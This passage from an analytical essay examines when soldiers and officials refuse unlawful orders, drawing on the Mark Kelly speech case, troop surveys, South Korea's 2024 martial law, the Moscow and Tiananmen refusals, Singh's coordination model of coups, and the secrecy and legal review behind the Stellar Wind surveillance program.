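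The government relied on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the court-martial conviction of Captain Howard Levy. Levy, an Army physician, had disobeyed an order to set up medical training for Special Forces soldiers and publicly urged troops at his base to refuse to fight in Vietnam. The Court reasoned that the military's need for obedience can justify limits on speech that would be unconstitutional for civilians. Lower courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect speech by service members that undermines the chain of command. The government argued that the same limits apply to Kelly because retired officers remain members of the armed forces and Congress expressly made them subject to the military's legal code.

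Leon rejected this argument with "Horsefeathers!" He wrote that Congress could subject retirees to military law but could not shrink the First Amendment by doing so. Every precedent the government cited on the limits of military speech concerned either people in active service or speech on bases. Those limits exist because soldiers have to respond instantly to commands, whereas retired officers live in civilian society. He thought the case for restricting Kelly was weaker still because legislators have an obligation to take positions on controversial questions.

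On appeal the government conceded that retired officers may have greater speech rights than active-duty troops in some respects. But it said Leon had gone much too far by treating them as civilians, and that under his ruling the military could not restrain even a retiree who urged disobedience to *lawful* orders. It argued that Kelly's seat on the Armed Services Committee made him a greater threat to military discipline because it gave him unusual influence over troops. John Bailey, the government's lawyer, told the judges that a retired officer who wants none of the obligations of military membership "must give up the benefits", as Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports.

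The government has a point about Leon's reasoning. It would be strange if a retired admiral who can still be recalled to duty had the same freedom as a newspaper columnist to urge a ship's crew to mutiny. Judge Florence Pan accepted at the hearing that retirees might fall under an intermediate standard. But the government had never proposed one to Leon. It had argued only that *Parker v. Levy* left Kelly's speech unprotected, so Leon needed to reject only that argument.

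Even under *Parker v. Levy*, the government must show that Kelly did something like what Levy did, and he did not do that in the video. Bailey agreed that Kelly never told anyone to disobey lawful orders. According to Law&Crime, Bailey argued that Hegseth had inferred a call to disobey lawful orders from a pattern of public statements. Kelly had told troops they could refuse illegal orders, criticized the Guard deployments, and called a reported boat strike an apparent war crime. In Hegseth's view, anyone who put these statements together would understand Kelly to be telling troops to refuse those missions.

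Speakers sometimes mean more than their words, so the inference isn't absurd, but Pan found it implausible that an average soldier would know enough of Kelly's other remarks to draw it. More fundamentally, a soldier who did draw it would be refusing lawful orders only if the operations were lawful. If the second strike happened as reported, a soldier who followed Kelly's advice would have refused an unlawful order, as the law requires. No court in Kelly's case has examined whether the operations were lawful. Hegseth declared in his letter that they were, much as the Pentagon assured Anthropic in their dispute that it obeys the law.

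Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) describes Pan and Judge Nina Pillard as clearly unwilling to equate Kelly with Levy. Pillard said that Annapolis, the naval academy, teaches its students to refuse illegal orders. Judge Karen Henderson was more sympathetic to the government. She said that Kelly's public criticism of the Guard deployments could only mean "stop the deployment". That may be what he meant, but a senator has other ways to stop a deployment, and Kelly had co-sponsored a bill on the subject. Henderson also reasoned that if the military can court-martial a retired officer, it can surely impose a lesser penalty, but this follows only if the Constitution would allow the court-martial.

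A final victory for Kelly would do little to protect people still in uniform. The government contends that an active-duty service member who spread the same message could be punished, and Leon's reasoning leaves that possibility open because it depends on Kelly's being retired. So the people a young soldier would be most likely to ask, such as a sergeant or a company commander, have less protection than a senator. They can repeat the rule in a classroom, but it is much less clear whether they could safely repeat it in the week of a contested deployment.

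The case may already have made some retired officers more careful about speaking publicly. Forty-one of them told Leon that many veterans were staying out of public debates for fear of official reprisal, and by the appeal 73 former admirals, generals and service secretaries had signed a brief for Kelly. These accounts come from his supporters, and nobody has measured how many veterans stayed silent. But most veterans don't have a senator's lawyers or public platform, and the threat to Kelly's pension probably worried some of them.

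### What troops say they would do

Five months before the video, a team led by the political scientist Charli Carpenter at the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty troops. The poll, which ran from 13 to 30 June 2025, asked them when they would disobey a superior and had them describe unlawful orders in their own words. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment, according to the team's own article, which Minnesota Lawyer (2025) republished.

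UMass Amherst (2025) summarizes the result as 80% of troops understanding their duty. That is the share left after subtracting those three answers, so it seems to include some people who accept that a soldier must refuse certain orders but cannot say which. Just over 40% gave a specific example. *Just follow orders or obey the law*, the researchers' later article in the Kiowa County Press, reports that 26% mentioned harming civilians. Another 15% gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops. Some respondents no longer trusted American law as a guide to what they should refuse.

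The researchers simplify the law a little when they write that following a superior's orders is no defense, since American law can excuse a soldier who carried out an order of doubtful legality. That exception matters here because respondents mostly named the kind of order Judge Halevi had in mind when he wrote of a black flag. Their answers are good evidence that the basic rule is widely known and that many troops can apply it to an easy case without prompting, but much weaker evidence of how troops would respond to an order that comes with a legal justification.

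The surveys also can't show how many would actually refuse. Carpenter calls this "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Respondents answer alone, with no sergeant waiting, and the military has taught them the correct answer. In September 1956, Lieutenant Dahan's men would probably have told a pollster that they would never shoot women on their way home from work. People may also fail to recognize the kind of order they said they would refuse. Someone who wrote "harming civilians" may not think of it when the briefing officer calls the men in the boat terrorists. Surveys can also underestimate refusal, since a private who says he would obey any order may find that he can't shoot a prisoner.

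The 9% is less reassuring than it may seem. If it held across the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active duty, it would come to more than 100,000 people. A commander who wanted something unlawful done could pick a unit he trusted, or try a second one after the first refused. The average soldier's response matters more when an operation is so large that it needs nearly everyone.

### Lawful orders for an unconstitutional end

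The lawmakers in the video spoke about illegal orders, but an operation can violate the Constitution even when almost nobody taking part receives an illegal order.

Suppose a president wants to keep the other party's supporters from voting. Federal law makes it a crime for an officer to bring troops to a polling place, except to repel armed enemies of the United States. An order to do that would be fairly plainly illegal to any captain who had heard of the statute, so the president doesn't give one. Instead, he cites a threat to public safety and has one company guard an electrical substation, another check vehicles on a bridge, and a third park its trucks outside a train station, all on election day in districts he expects to lose. Many voters see the soldiers and stay home.

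A sergeant who guards the substation is doing an ordinary military task that harms nobody. She may suspect why she was sent there, especially if she knows the city, but she has seen no plan. If she refuses, the court-martial will presume that the order was lawful, and nothing in the order itself suggests otherwise. Her lawyer would have to prove a purpose that exists in the minds of a few people in Washington, and the prosecution would cite past attacks on substations as a reason to guard this one.

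A general who helped choose the districts could be guilty of conspiring to deprive people of their rights, a federal crime, if he knew that the purpose was to keep them from voting. The order to plan the operation was therefore unlawful for him, although the order to guard the substation was not unlawful for her. The duty to refuse falls on the few people who know the purpose, and a president can choose most of them.

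On 12 June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had taken control of California's National Guard unlawfully, and within hours an appeals court put the ruling on hold. A Guard soldier standing outside a federal building in Los Angeles that night could not have known which court was right, but he committed no crime by standing there in either case. The law does not require soldiers to refuse such an order, and it gives them little protection if they do.

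If soldiers could refuse any order whose purpose they suspected, a sergeant who disliked the president might refuse almost any order. A more modest step is to require commanders to write down the purpose and legal basis of a domestic deployment, so that soldiers could compare their orders with the stated reason. A president could still lie about the purpose, but his officers would have to sign the false statement, and some of them might refuse. Judge advocates would be the natural reviewers of these statements, which is another reason their independence matters.

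### Presidential immunity

In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within his core constitutional powers. He has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can sometimes overcome, for his other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. The Court also ruled that judges may not examine a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. In the election-day example, the motive is almost the only thing wrong with the president's conduct.

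The ruling did not make any order lawful, because immunity only prevents prosecution, and this immunity covers only the president. If a diplomat with immunity tells a local gardener to burn down the neighbor's garage, the police can still arrest the gardener. Likewise, a soldier who kills a prisoner on a president's order commits murder, and he may be the only person a court can punish. The manifest-illegality test applies to him as it did before 2024.

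The ruling probably still makes it harder for subordinates to refuse. A president who fears prosecution less has less reason to hesitate before giving an unlawful order, so subordinates may receive more of them. He can also promise pardons. The Constitution lets him pardon federal crimes, including those tried by court-martial, and the Court treated pardons as one of the core powers for which his immunity is absolute. In 2019 Trump pardoned First Lieutenant Clint Lorance, whom a court-martial had convicted of murder for ordering his men to fire on unarmed Afghans. Soldiers from Lorance's platoon had testified against him.

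A promised pardon greatly weakens the threat of prosecution, which Goldsmith called a very powerful check. But the president can break the promise, and he cannot pardon crimes under state law. If soldiers killed protesters in Chicago, they could still face murder charges in Illinois, though they would argue that federal law had authorized the killings. On the high seas, where the boat strikes took place, state prosecutors would probably have no case, so a federal pardon would probably rule out prosecution in American courts.

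## South Korea, December 2024: soldiers and police who held back

### The night of 3 December

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television. He said he was protecting South Korea from "anti-state" forces, by which he meant the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and had cut his budget and impeached several of his officials. Under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can vote to end martial law, so Yoon had to prevent 151 members from meeting to vote.

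Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police officers at all the sites that night, including just under 700 soldiers at the Assembly. The Constitutional Court set out Yoon's orders to them in the ruling that removed him from office in April 2025, which the Korea Herald translated in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025). Yoon phoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Special forces arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Yoon told their commander and others that the lawmakers seemed to lack a quorum, so they should "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there". The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had the military's counterintelligence command look for 14 people, including the speaker and the party leaders, to arrest if necessary.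 Other troops entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems.

Shortly after 11 p.m. the Seoul police, unsure whether they could lawfully keep lawmakers out of the National Assembly, let them through the gates for about half an hour, then closed the gates again. Some members who came later climbed the perimeter wall, and others never got in. Staff inside piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m. 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon's cabinet lifted the decree at about 4:30 a.m.

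### Where the order stopped

Three days later NPR reported that the military had refused an order to remove the lawmakers (OPB, *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment*, 2024). According to later testimony, however, several generals seem to have passed the order on.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, told prosecutors that the defense minister had called him at least ten times that night to press for troops (The Korea Times, 2024). He also testified that Yoon told him on a secure phone to drag people out. The minister claimed that he had said *yowon*, meaning commandos, not *euiwon*, meaning lawmakers, but Kwak called this false (The Korea Times, 2025). One of Kwak's brigade commanders said that Kwak relayed the order and added that the troops should cut off the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business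 Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Soldiers cut the power to part of the basement a few minutes after the vote.

Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, who headed the command that defends the capital, received the same kind of call. He later said in court that he had thought the order "not normal", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*. An officer who overheard his calls testified that Yoon wanted the troops to shoot their way through the door if they had to. The officer also said that Yoon told Lee to keep going after the vote because he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. The officer had at first believed the president was acting lawfully.

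Lee passed the order to Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who became the best known of those who refused orders that night. Cho testified that no soldier could have taken it for a normal order. He said he asked Lee to reconsider and told the units still on their way not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. "I needed time to think," he said, according to Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon’s trial*. The legal blog I-CONnect counted him among the "hidden heroes" of the crisis, and the defense ministry gave him a medal in September 2025. On 19 August 2026 Kwon Chang-young, the second special prosecutor to investigate the crisis, indicted him for playing an important part in the insurrection.

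The two sides disagree about a period of less than half an hour. According to Segye Ilbo (2026), one of Cho's battalions set off for the Assembly at about 11:10 p.m., and at 11:17 he told his units to bring batons. He received Lee's order to remove the lawmakers at 12:43 a.m. Kwon's team has testimony that Cho then told the men at the bridge to leave their guns and blank rounds in the vehicles and go in with batons. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* quotes him as adding, "Your mission is to remove people from inside the National Assembly." At around 1 a.m. he told them to stand by. Kwon's team believes he changed course only once the vote had passed. Cho says he took the deployment for a surprise counterterrorism drill and kept his men at the bridge so that they would not have to carry out the order.

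Cho Eun-suk, the special prosecutor who led the earlier investigation, had declined to charge Colonel Cho Sung-hyun. He concluded that the colonel had responded passively and, in the end, refused.

### Slow compliance

Two prosecutors could read the colonel's conduct so differently because he never openly refused. A commander who says no can lose his command within minutes, and his replacement can move the trucks. If he says yes but leaves the trucks parked, he keeps his command. He also runs less risk, since he can blame traffic or an unclear order. Such slow compliance is probably much more common than open refusal, and AI forces, which need not hesitate, might not resist in this way.

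The same ambiguity hurts Cho if he has to defend himself in court. Kwon's team has a recording in which he tells a caller, presumably Lee, that he will continue the operation. Either an obedient officer or one who was stalling would have said that.

Even by his own account, Cho obeyed the order to send troops to the Assembly and balked only at the later order to drag out elected lawmakers before they could vote. The legality of the first order was doubtful, at least to someone who had just heard the president declare an emergency, while the second seems close to manifestly unlawful. Kwon's team rejects this defense, arguing that Cho knew when he sent the troops that there was no terrorist threat and that the purpose was unconstitutional.

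Prosecuting Cho may discourage others from stopping. A colonel who has sent his men to a parliament and begins to doubt the operation may conclude from Cho's case that turning back might not help him. But if prosecutors excused everyone who stopped by 1 a.m., officers could safely obey until they saw who was winning. If Kwon proves his case, perhaps the best answer is to convict Cho for his earlier actions but greatly reduce his sentence because he turned back.

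Inaction by lower-ranking officers slowed the operation, but inaction at the top of the military let it continue. Kwon also indicted Kim Myung-soo, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for helping to set up the martial law command and for taking no action while troops entered the Assembly. *Special counsel indicts ex-JCS chief over martial law involvement* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kim's aides told him several times that the declaration was procedurally flawed and that he should pull the troops back. Kim says that the defense minister had taken over command and sidelined him.

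The ministry's chief legal officer, Hong Chang-sik, is charged with dereliction of duty for failing to give the minister necessary legal advice, The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports. But lawyers at the counterintelligence command objected that night, according to testimony, when their superiors wanted to seize the election commission's servers. The teams the command sent for the servers loitered at rest stops and convenience stores and never entered the commission.

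### What the courts have decided

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges considered sending troops to stop the Assembly from functioning the decisive act. They did not treat the unlawful declaration as an insurrection in itself, because that might deter a president from using the army in a real emergency. The defense minister got 30 years and the police chief 12. Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court had already removed the police chief from his post in December 2025 for carrying out Yoon's orders.

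An appeal court will rule on Yoon's insurrection verdict on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). His first final sentence came in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years in prison for offenses that included bypassing his cabinet and resisting arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In a separate case, prosecutors say he ordered drone flights to Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, and an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

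For the people under Yoon, guilt has depended heavily on what they knew. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the February judgment acquitted a retired colonel and a senior police officer because prosecutors had not proved that they understood and shared the unconstitutional purpose. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for aiding the decree. It held, by nine votes to three, that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon when he gathered ministers for a cabinet meeting.

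### Refusal, crowds and bad planning

The Constitutional Court credited the speed of the Assembly's vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police whose "performance of duties" was "passive". The court was explaining why the failure of martial law did not make Yoon's conduct any less serious, so it had no need to decide why the soldiers were passive or how much they contributed compared with the crowd. Its sentence therefore does not prove that soldiers saved South Korean democracy, although people often cite it as proof.

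Some of their restraint may have been part of the plan, and soldiers who left their ammunition behind on instructions were not refusing an order. When it sentenced Yoon, the district court counted in his favor that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony that he wanted soldiers to shoot through a door, though he may have become more reckless as the vote approached.

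The district court also found that the plan was not very sophisticated, and the helicopter flights are an example. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flight. The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight. Without the delay, they would have arrived soon after 11, when far fewer lawmakers were inside. The airspace officers may have done more to protect the vote than anyone at Seogang Bridge, by following a procedure that Yoon's planners had not prepared for.

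The crowd's effect is harder to separate from the soldiers' own reluctance. Thousands of people surrounded the Assembly, and soldiers would have had to hurt some of them to move quickly. At the election commission, where there was no crowd, troops carried out their orders within minutes. This suggests the crowd mattered, but the commission was also an easier assignment in other ways. The men there came from an intelligence unit picked for the job, and a soldier filming a server room may not feel he is doing anything terrible.

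Special forces could very probably have stopped the vote by using all the force available to them, since only unarmed staff and some furniture blocked their way. Their restraint was therefore necessary for the vote to succeed. But it had several causes, and the evidence does not show that refusal alone would have been enough. Cho's countermand came at about the time of the vote, so it can hardly explain why the vote succeeded. It may have mattered more afterward, if Yoon really wanted to try again and his commanders no longer had fresh troops at the building.

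### Coups as coordination problems

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a more general explanation of why soldiers hold back. He argues that military coups resemble coordination games more than battles or elections. Officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters succeed by making their victory look inevitable, which is why they rush to seize the radio station.

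Suppose an officer thinks a coup will succeed with probability *p*. If he refuses to take part and it succeeds, the new rulers will give him a punishment of severity *S*. If he obeys and it fails, a court will give him one of severity *F*. Leaving his conscience aside, he obeys when *pS* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *S*). If both punishments are ten years in prison, he obeys when he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. If he faces 12 years for obeying and five for refusing, he obeys only when he thinks the chance of success is above about 71%.

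Every refusal an officer hears about lowers his estimate of *p* and may push it below the threshold. If he refuses, his refusal can do the same to the next officer. But a ruler who quickly replaces the first refuser, or keeps the refusal secret, can keep everyone else's estimate where it was. So refusal tends to work when it spreads faster than the ruler can find replacements.

The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, one of Singh's cases, fits this well. Senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house and sent tanks into the capital. They failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who condemned them from the top of a tank outside the Russian parliament. State television showed part of the scene that evening. The plotters then planned to storm the parliament building in the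 early hours of 21 August. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops were to clear a path through the crowd for Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit.

Alpha's officers had seen the crowd, expected a massacre, and told their commander they would not go. The paratroop generals stalled and kept in touch with Yeltsin's side, and the interior ministry troops also held back. No unit wanted to go in alone, so each had more reason to stay away once it heard that another might not come. Three young men died in a clash with armored vehicles nearby, but the assault never happened, and by that afternoon the coup had collapsed. Much of this account comes from the officers themselves, who had good reason after Yeltsin won to remember refusing firmly. Even so, the plotters had enough soldiers in Moscow to take the building and could not get them to act together.

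In Beijing in 1989, a much clearer refusal failed. On 18 May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, left the hospital to receive orders. His army was to send 15,000 men with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armored vehicles into the capital by 20 May to enforce martial law against the pro-democracy protests. He replied that the protests were a mass political movement that needed a political solution, and that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in such a crowd. He said that his superiors had appointed him and could also dismiss him.

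Xu Qinxian's words come from the record of his secret court-martial in 1990. A six-hour video of the trial surfaced online in 2025, as The New York Times reported in *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), and a transcript appears in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). Xu disputed some of the phrases witnesses attributed to him, but he did not dispute that he had declined to take part.

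Under pressure from his superiors, however, Xu phoned his army's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, and passed the order on. By Wang's account, Xu added that he could not command and that the others should decide who would. Xu told the court that the army as a unit should carry out the order and that only he was unwilling to participate. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and distinguished it from obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel. This was a sensible defense in a Chinese military court. It also describes why the refusal had so little effect, since the leadership needed the 38th Army and could do without Xu.

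The Chinese leadership also had time to bring in more troops. When soldiers first tried to enter Beijing, on the night of 19 May, crowds blocked them, and they pulled back to the outskirts. Over the next two weeks the leadership brought in many more units, and on the night of 3 June it sent them to clear the city by force. The 38th Army, under other officers, led the advance from the west, where soldiers killed many of the victims. The 28th Army stalled among angry crowds the next day and its commanders lost their posts, but by then other troops held Tiananmen Square. According to press accounts, Xu was sentenced to five years in prison.

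News of Xu's refusal did get out. At the trial the prosecutor read aloud foreign press reports about it and leaflets from the square that called him a "Hero of Democracy". But Xu had made no appeal to other commanders, and they had little reason to expect the Communist Party to lose. Singh's theory explains well why most of them obeyed, but it is weaker at explaining why Xu refused even though he apparently expected the operation to go ahead without him. The first person to refuse has no earlier refusal to watch, and may need a motive other than joining the winning side.

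Seoul fits the theory only in part. Yoon was already commander-in-chief, so officers were used to obeying him and he didn't need to persuade them that a new government was coming. But he neglected the news media, which Singh would have warned him against. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court let stand a finding that Han had discussed with other officials cutting off power and water to critical outlets. But broadcasters stayed on the air and showed lawmakers climbing the wall. Anyone with a phone could see that the operation was going badly, and then that the Assembly had voted.

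There is much less evidence that one unit in Seoul held back because it saw another doing so. The officers who explained themselves spoke mainly about the order they had received. If Kwon is right that Cho turned around only after the vote, Cho behaved much as Singh would predict, waiting until the outcome was clear. If Cho is telling the truth, he made that decision while the lawmakers could still have lost, and Singh's theory explains it hardly better than it explains Xu's.

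Yoon also had far less time than the leaders in Beijing, who had 16 days between Xu's refusal and the assault to find other commanders and bring in more troops. About 18 minutes passed between the order that reached Cho at 12:43 and the vote, so even a colonel who only wanted time to think could use up most of them.

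## The Stellar Wind surveillance program: how secrecy hid doubtful legality

The people who worked on Stellar Wind, a secret American surveillance program, knew much less about what their president wanted than the soldiers in Seoul, whose president had announced martial law on television. President George W. Bush authorized the program on 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks. It let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collect some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order. The NSA also collected metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, without the content. Most of the agency's staff never saw the president's order, and access to the legal opinion behind it was even more restricted.

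The best accounts come from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies. Congress told five of them to review the program, and in July 2009 they published an *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The fuller version, including the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), stayed classified until The New York Times sued for it. That office announced a partial release in 2015. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) wrote its own account, and Edward Snowden later disclosed a draft of it.

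### Clearances and compartments

A clearance, which the government grants after a background check, lets an official handle secrets up to a certain level: confidential, secret or top secret. Under the need-to-know rule, the official may see only the information at those levels that an assigned task requires. For the most sensitive matters, including Stellar Wind, the government adds a compartment, a body of information with its own list of people who may see it. The Defense Department runs similar special access programs for some weapons and operations, and does not publicly admit that all of them exist. Someone with a top secret clearance can work near such a program for years without hearing of it.

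An official with authority over the compartment reads a person in by approving the request, briefing them and usually having them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The briefing may be short. Jack Goldsmith, the legal scholar who calls subordinates' fear of prosecution a powerful check, took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003. His Stellar Wind briefing took about five minutes. He remarked afterward that the program didn't seem so bad, but after three weeks of study he had changed his mind.

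The NSA had cleared about 90 of its employees for the program within a week. The total across the government passed 190 in the first 30 days and 500 by June 2002. The NSA Office of the Inspector General put it at 3,033 by January 2007. Of these people, 1,936 worked at the NSA, 467 at the FBI, 460 at the CIA, 64 in the rest of the Justice Department and 60 in Congress.

The NSA could clear the analysts and technicians it needed for the program, but the White House decided whether to clear judges, members of Congress, Justice Department lawyers and the NSA's own inspector general, who had to wait until August 2002. As a result, it was harder for people whose job was to question the program to get access than for those who would carry it out.

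Even people given access to the program saw only part of it. Until May 2005, one level of access covered only the fact that the program existed, and another covered its targets. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, kept the president's authorization in his safe, and a few lawyers and managers could read it. The head of the counterterrorism section was not allowed to read it, even though he approved requests to intercept particular people's communications. NSA lawyers answered his staff's questions and told managers by email when the authorization's terms changed.

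The inspector general found that this restriction was a primary cause of two early violations, in which staff exceeded an order they were not allowed to read. At first, the NSA did not report such violations to the usual overseers, because none of them had the clearance to receive the report. From March 2003 it reported violations to the president, and Hayden began sending a few managers letters explaining the authorization.

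### One lawyer's opinion

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. It also makes it a crime for officials to wiretap without authorization. The government therefore needed a legal argument for not following the statute when it ran the program.

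Attorney General John Ashcroft first learned of the program on 4 October 2001 and approved the authorization "as to form and legality" the same day. An aide, Daniel Levin, recalled Ashcroft saying that someone had pushed the paper in front of him and told him to sign. Levin thought it unfair that Ashcroft had no one to advise him, and the White House agreed to let one lawyer know about the program: John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel. The rest of the executive branch treats that office's opinions as authoritative. Yoo had previously written only about a hypothetical program, and his first opinion on the actual one is dated 2 November, almost four weeks after the NSA began operations.

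The office normally has two deputies review an opinion before its head approves it, but Yoo worked alone. His superior, Jay Bybee, never gained access to the program and later learned of Yoo's work from the press. Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general, never gained access either, though Ashcroft had requested it for him. Until May 2003, the only other Justice Department official outside the FBI who knew of the program was James Baker, who ran the office that applied for FISA orders.

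Yoo's opinion relied on the president's constitutional power as commander in chief. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches that protect national security. He added that courts should avoid reading a statute in a way that creates a constitutional conflict if another reading is reasonable, and that Congress had not made clear in FISA that it meant to limit this power.

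But FISA allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress thought about wartime and decided that 15 days was enough. Yoo mentioned neither this provision nor *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to supply the Korean War. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A second reader might have noticed either omission. In a 2002 memorandum, Yoo repeated the claim that Congress had not clearly restricted the president. The office disowned that claim in January 2009 as "not supported by convincing reasoning".

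The NSA could not check his work. Its general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked for the opinion a few weeks after the program began. David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney and the drafter of the president's authorizations, refused to hand it over but read him a paragraph or two over a secure telephone. In December 2003 the NSA's inspector general, Joel Brenner, and its deputy general counsel asked again at a meeting. Addington, who had turned up unexpectedly, refused again and, as Goldsmith recalled, "bit [Brenner's] head off". Addington said any request had to come from Hayden, who never made one.

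Deitz and Brenner maintained that they had been able to judge the program's legality for themselves, and Deitz had told Hayden on 5 October 2001 that it was lawful. But the NSA's lawyers did not formally record their reasoning, and one told investigators that his main concern was whether "Justice was comfortable with it". At this point "Justice" meant Ashcroft, who relied on Yoo. The analysts relied on the NSA's lawyers. Only one set of lawyers had produced a written argument, and the others had never had a chance to test it, although several sets appeared to have approved the program.

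### The lawyers who looked again

Patrick Philbin replaced Yoo as Ashcroft's adviser on the program in late May 2003. He understood that his job was to review the latest terrorist threat assessment and advise Ashcroft on renewing the program. He read Yoo's opinions anyway and noticed that they left out the 15-day provision. Then he found errors in a summary Yoo had prepared, which made him think the whole legal analysis was "screwed up". He had practiced telecommunications law, and he visited the NSA three times that summer to find out what it was really doing. Goldsmith later said that "ninety-nine out of a hundred" lawyers in his place would have relied on the existing opinions.

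Goldsmith's estimate is an admirer's guess, but it is plausible, because checking a predecessor's work makes trouble for everyone when superiors only want a signature. Addington had also told Philbin not to discuss the program with Baker, so Philbin could consult only Ashcroft until Goldsmith joined him in November.

Even Philbin and Goldsmith moved slowly. In August 2003 Philbin told Ashcroft that the analysis was flawed but its conclusions were probably right, so he could go on certifying the program. Goldsmith gave similar advice in December and January. This advice made some sense, because a bad argument can have a correct conclusion. They eventually found different support for most of the program in Congress's September 2001 resolution authorizing force against those responsible for the attacks, but they could not find any for the bulk collection of Internet metadata.

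On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft went into the hospital, and James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, took over his powers. Comey had gained access to the program only weeks before. On Goldsmith's advice he refused to recertify it. On 10 March White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital room but failed to get his signature. The next day Bush renewed the program with a certification from Gonzales.

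Hayden then had to decide whether the NSA would act without the attorney general's approval. Addington asked him, "Will you do it?" Hayden consulted his staff and went ahead. He said he did so because members of Congress had supported the program at a briefing the day before, he knew its value, and the NSA's lawyers, who had not seen Yoo's opinion, considered it legal.

Ashcroft, Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and other senior officials were prepared to resign if the program continued unchanged. Comey and Mueller met the president, and on 19 March he withdrew the NSA's authority to collect Internet metadata in bulk. The NSA stopped a week later and blocked access to the Internet metadata it already held. It continued to collect telephone metadata and the content of calls and emails.

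On 14 July the surveillance court signed an order that gave the NSA essentially the same authority over Internet metadata, but specified which data links the agency could use and limited who could see the results. The confrontation had interrupted one of the program's four kinds of collection for 110 days. It also brought that collection before a judge and gave the rest a better legal argument, so it achieved more than a temporary pause. But it did not end the surveillance, nor had the officials intended it to. During the dispute, Comey told his department to keep cooperating with the NSA, and Levin told Hayden that he did not need to stop anything.

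The threat to resign probably worked because so many senior officials made it together in an election year. A president can replace an attorney general, but if the head of the FBI had left at the same time, reporters and Congress would have demanded to know why, and Bush could not have answered without exposing the program.

### Why almost nobody had grounds to refuse

Suppose the FBI links a telephone number to a terrorist and sends the number to the NSA. A shift coordinator checks the request against criteria from the lawyers. An analyst looks up which numbers have been in contact with that number, and then which numbers have been in contact with those. This is called contact chaining, and many of the analysts had done it for years with Russian communications. The analyst writes a short report. A team at FBI headquarters removes any sign of where the information came from and sends the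 report to a field office, marked for use only as a lead. An agent there receives a telephone number and a vague claim about terrorism.

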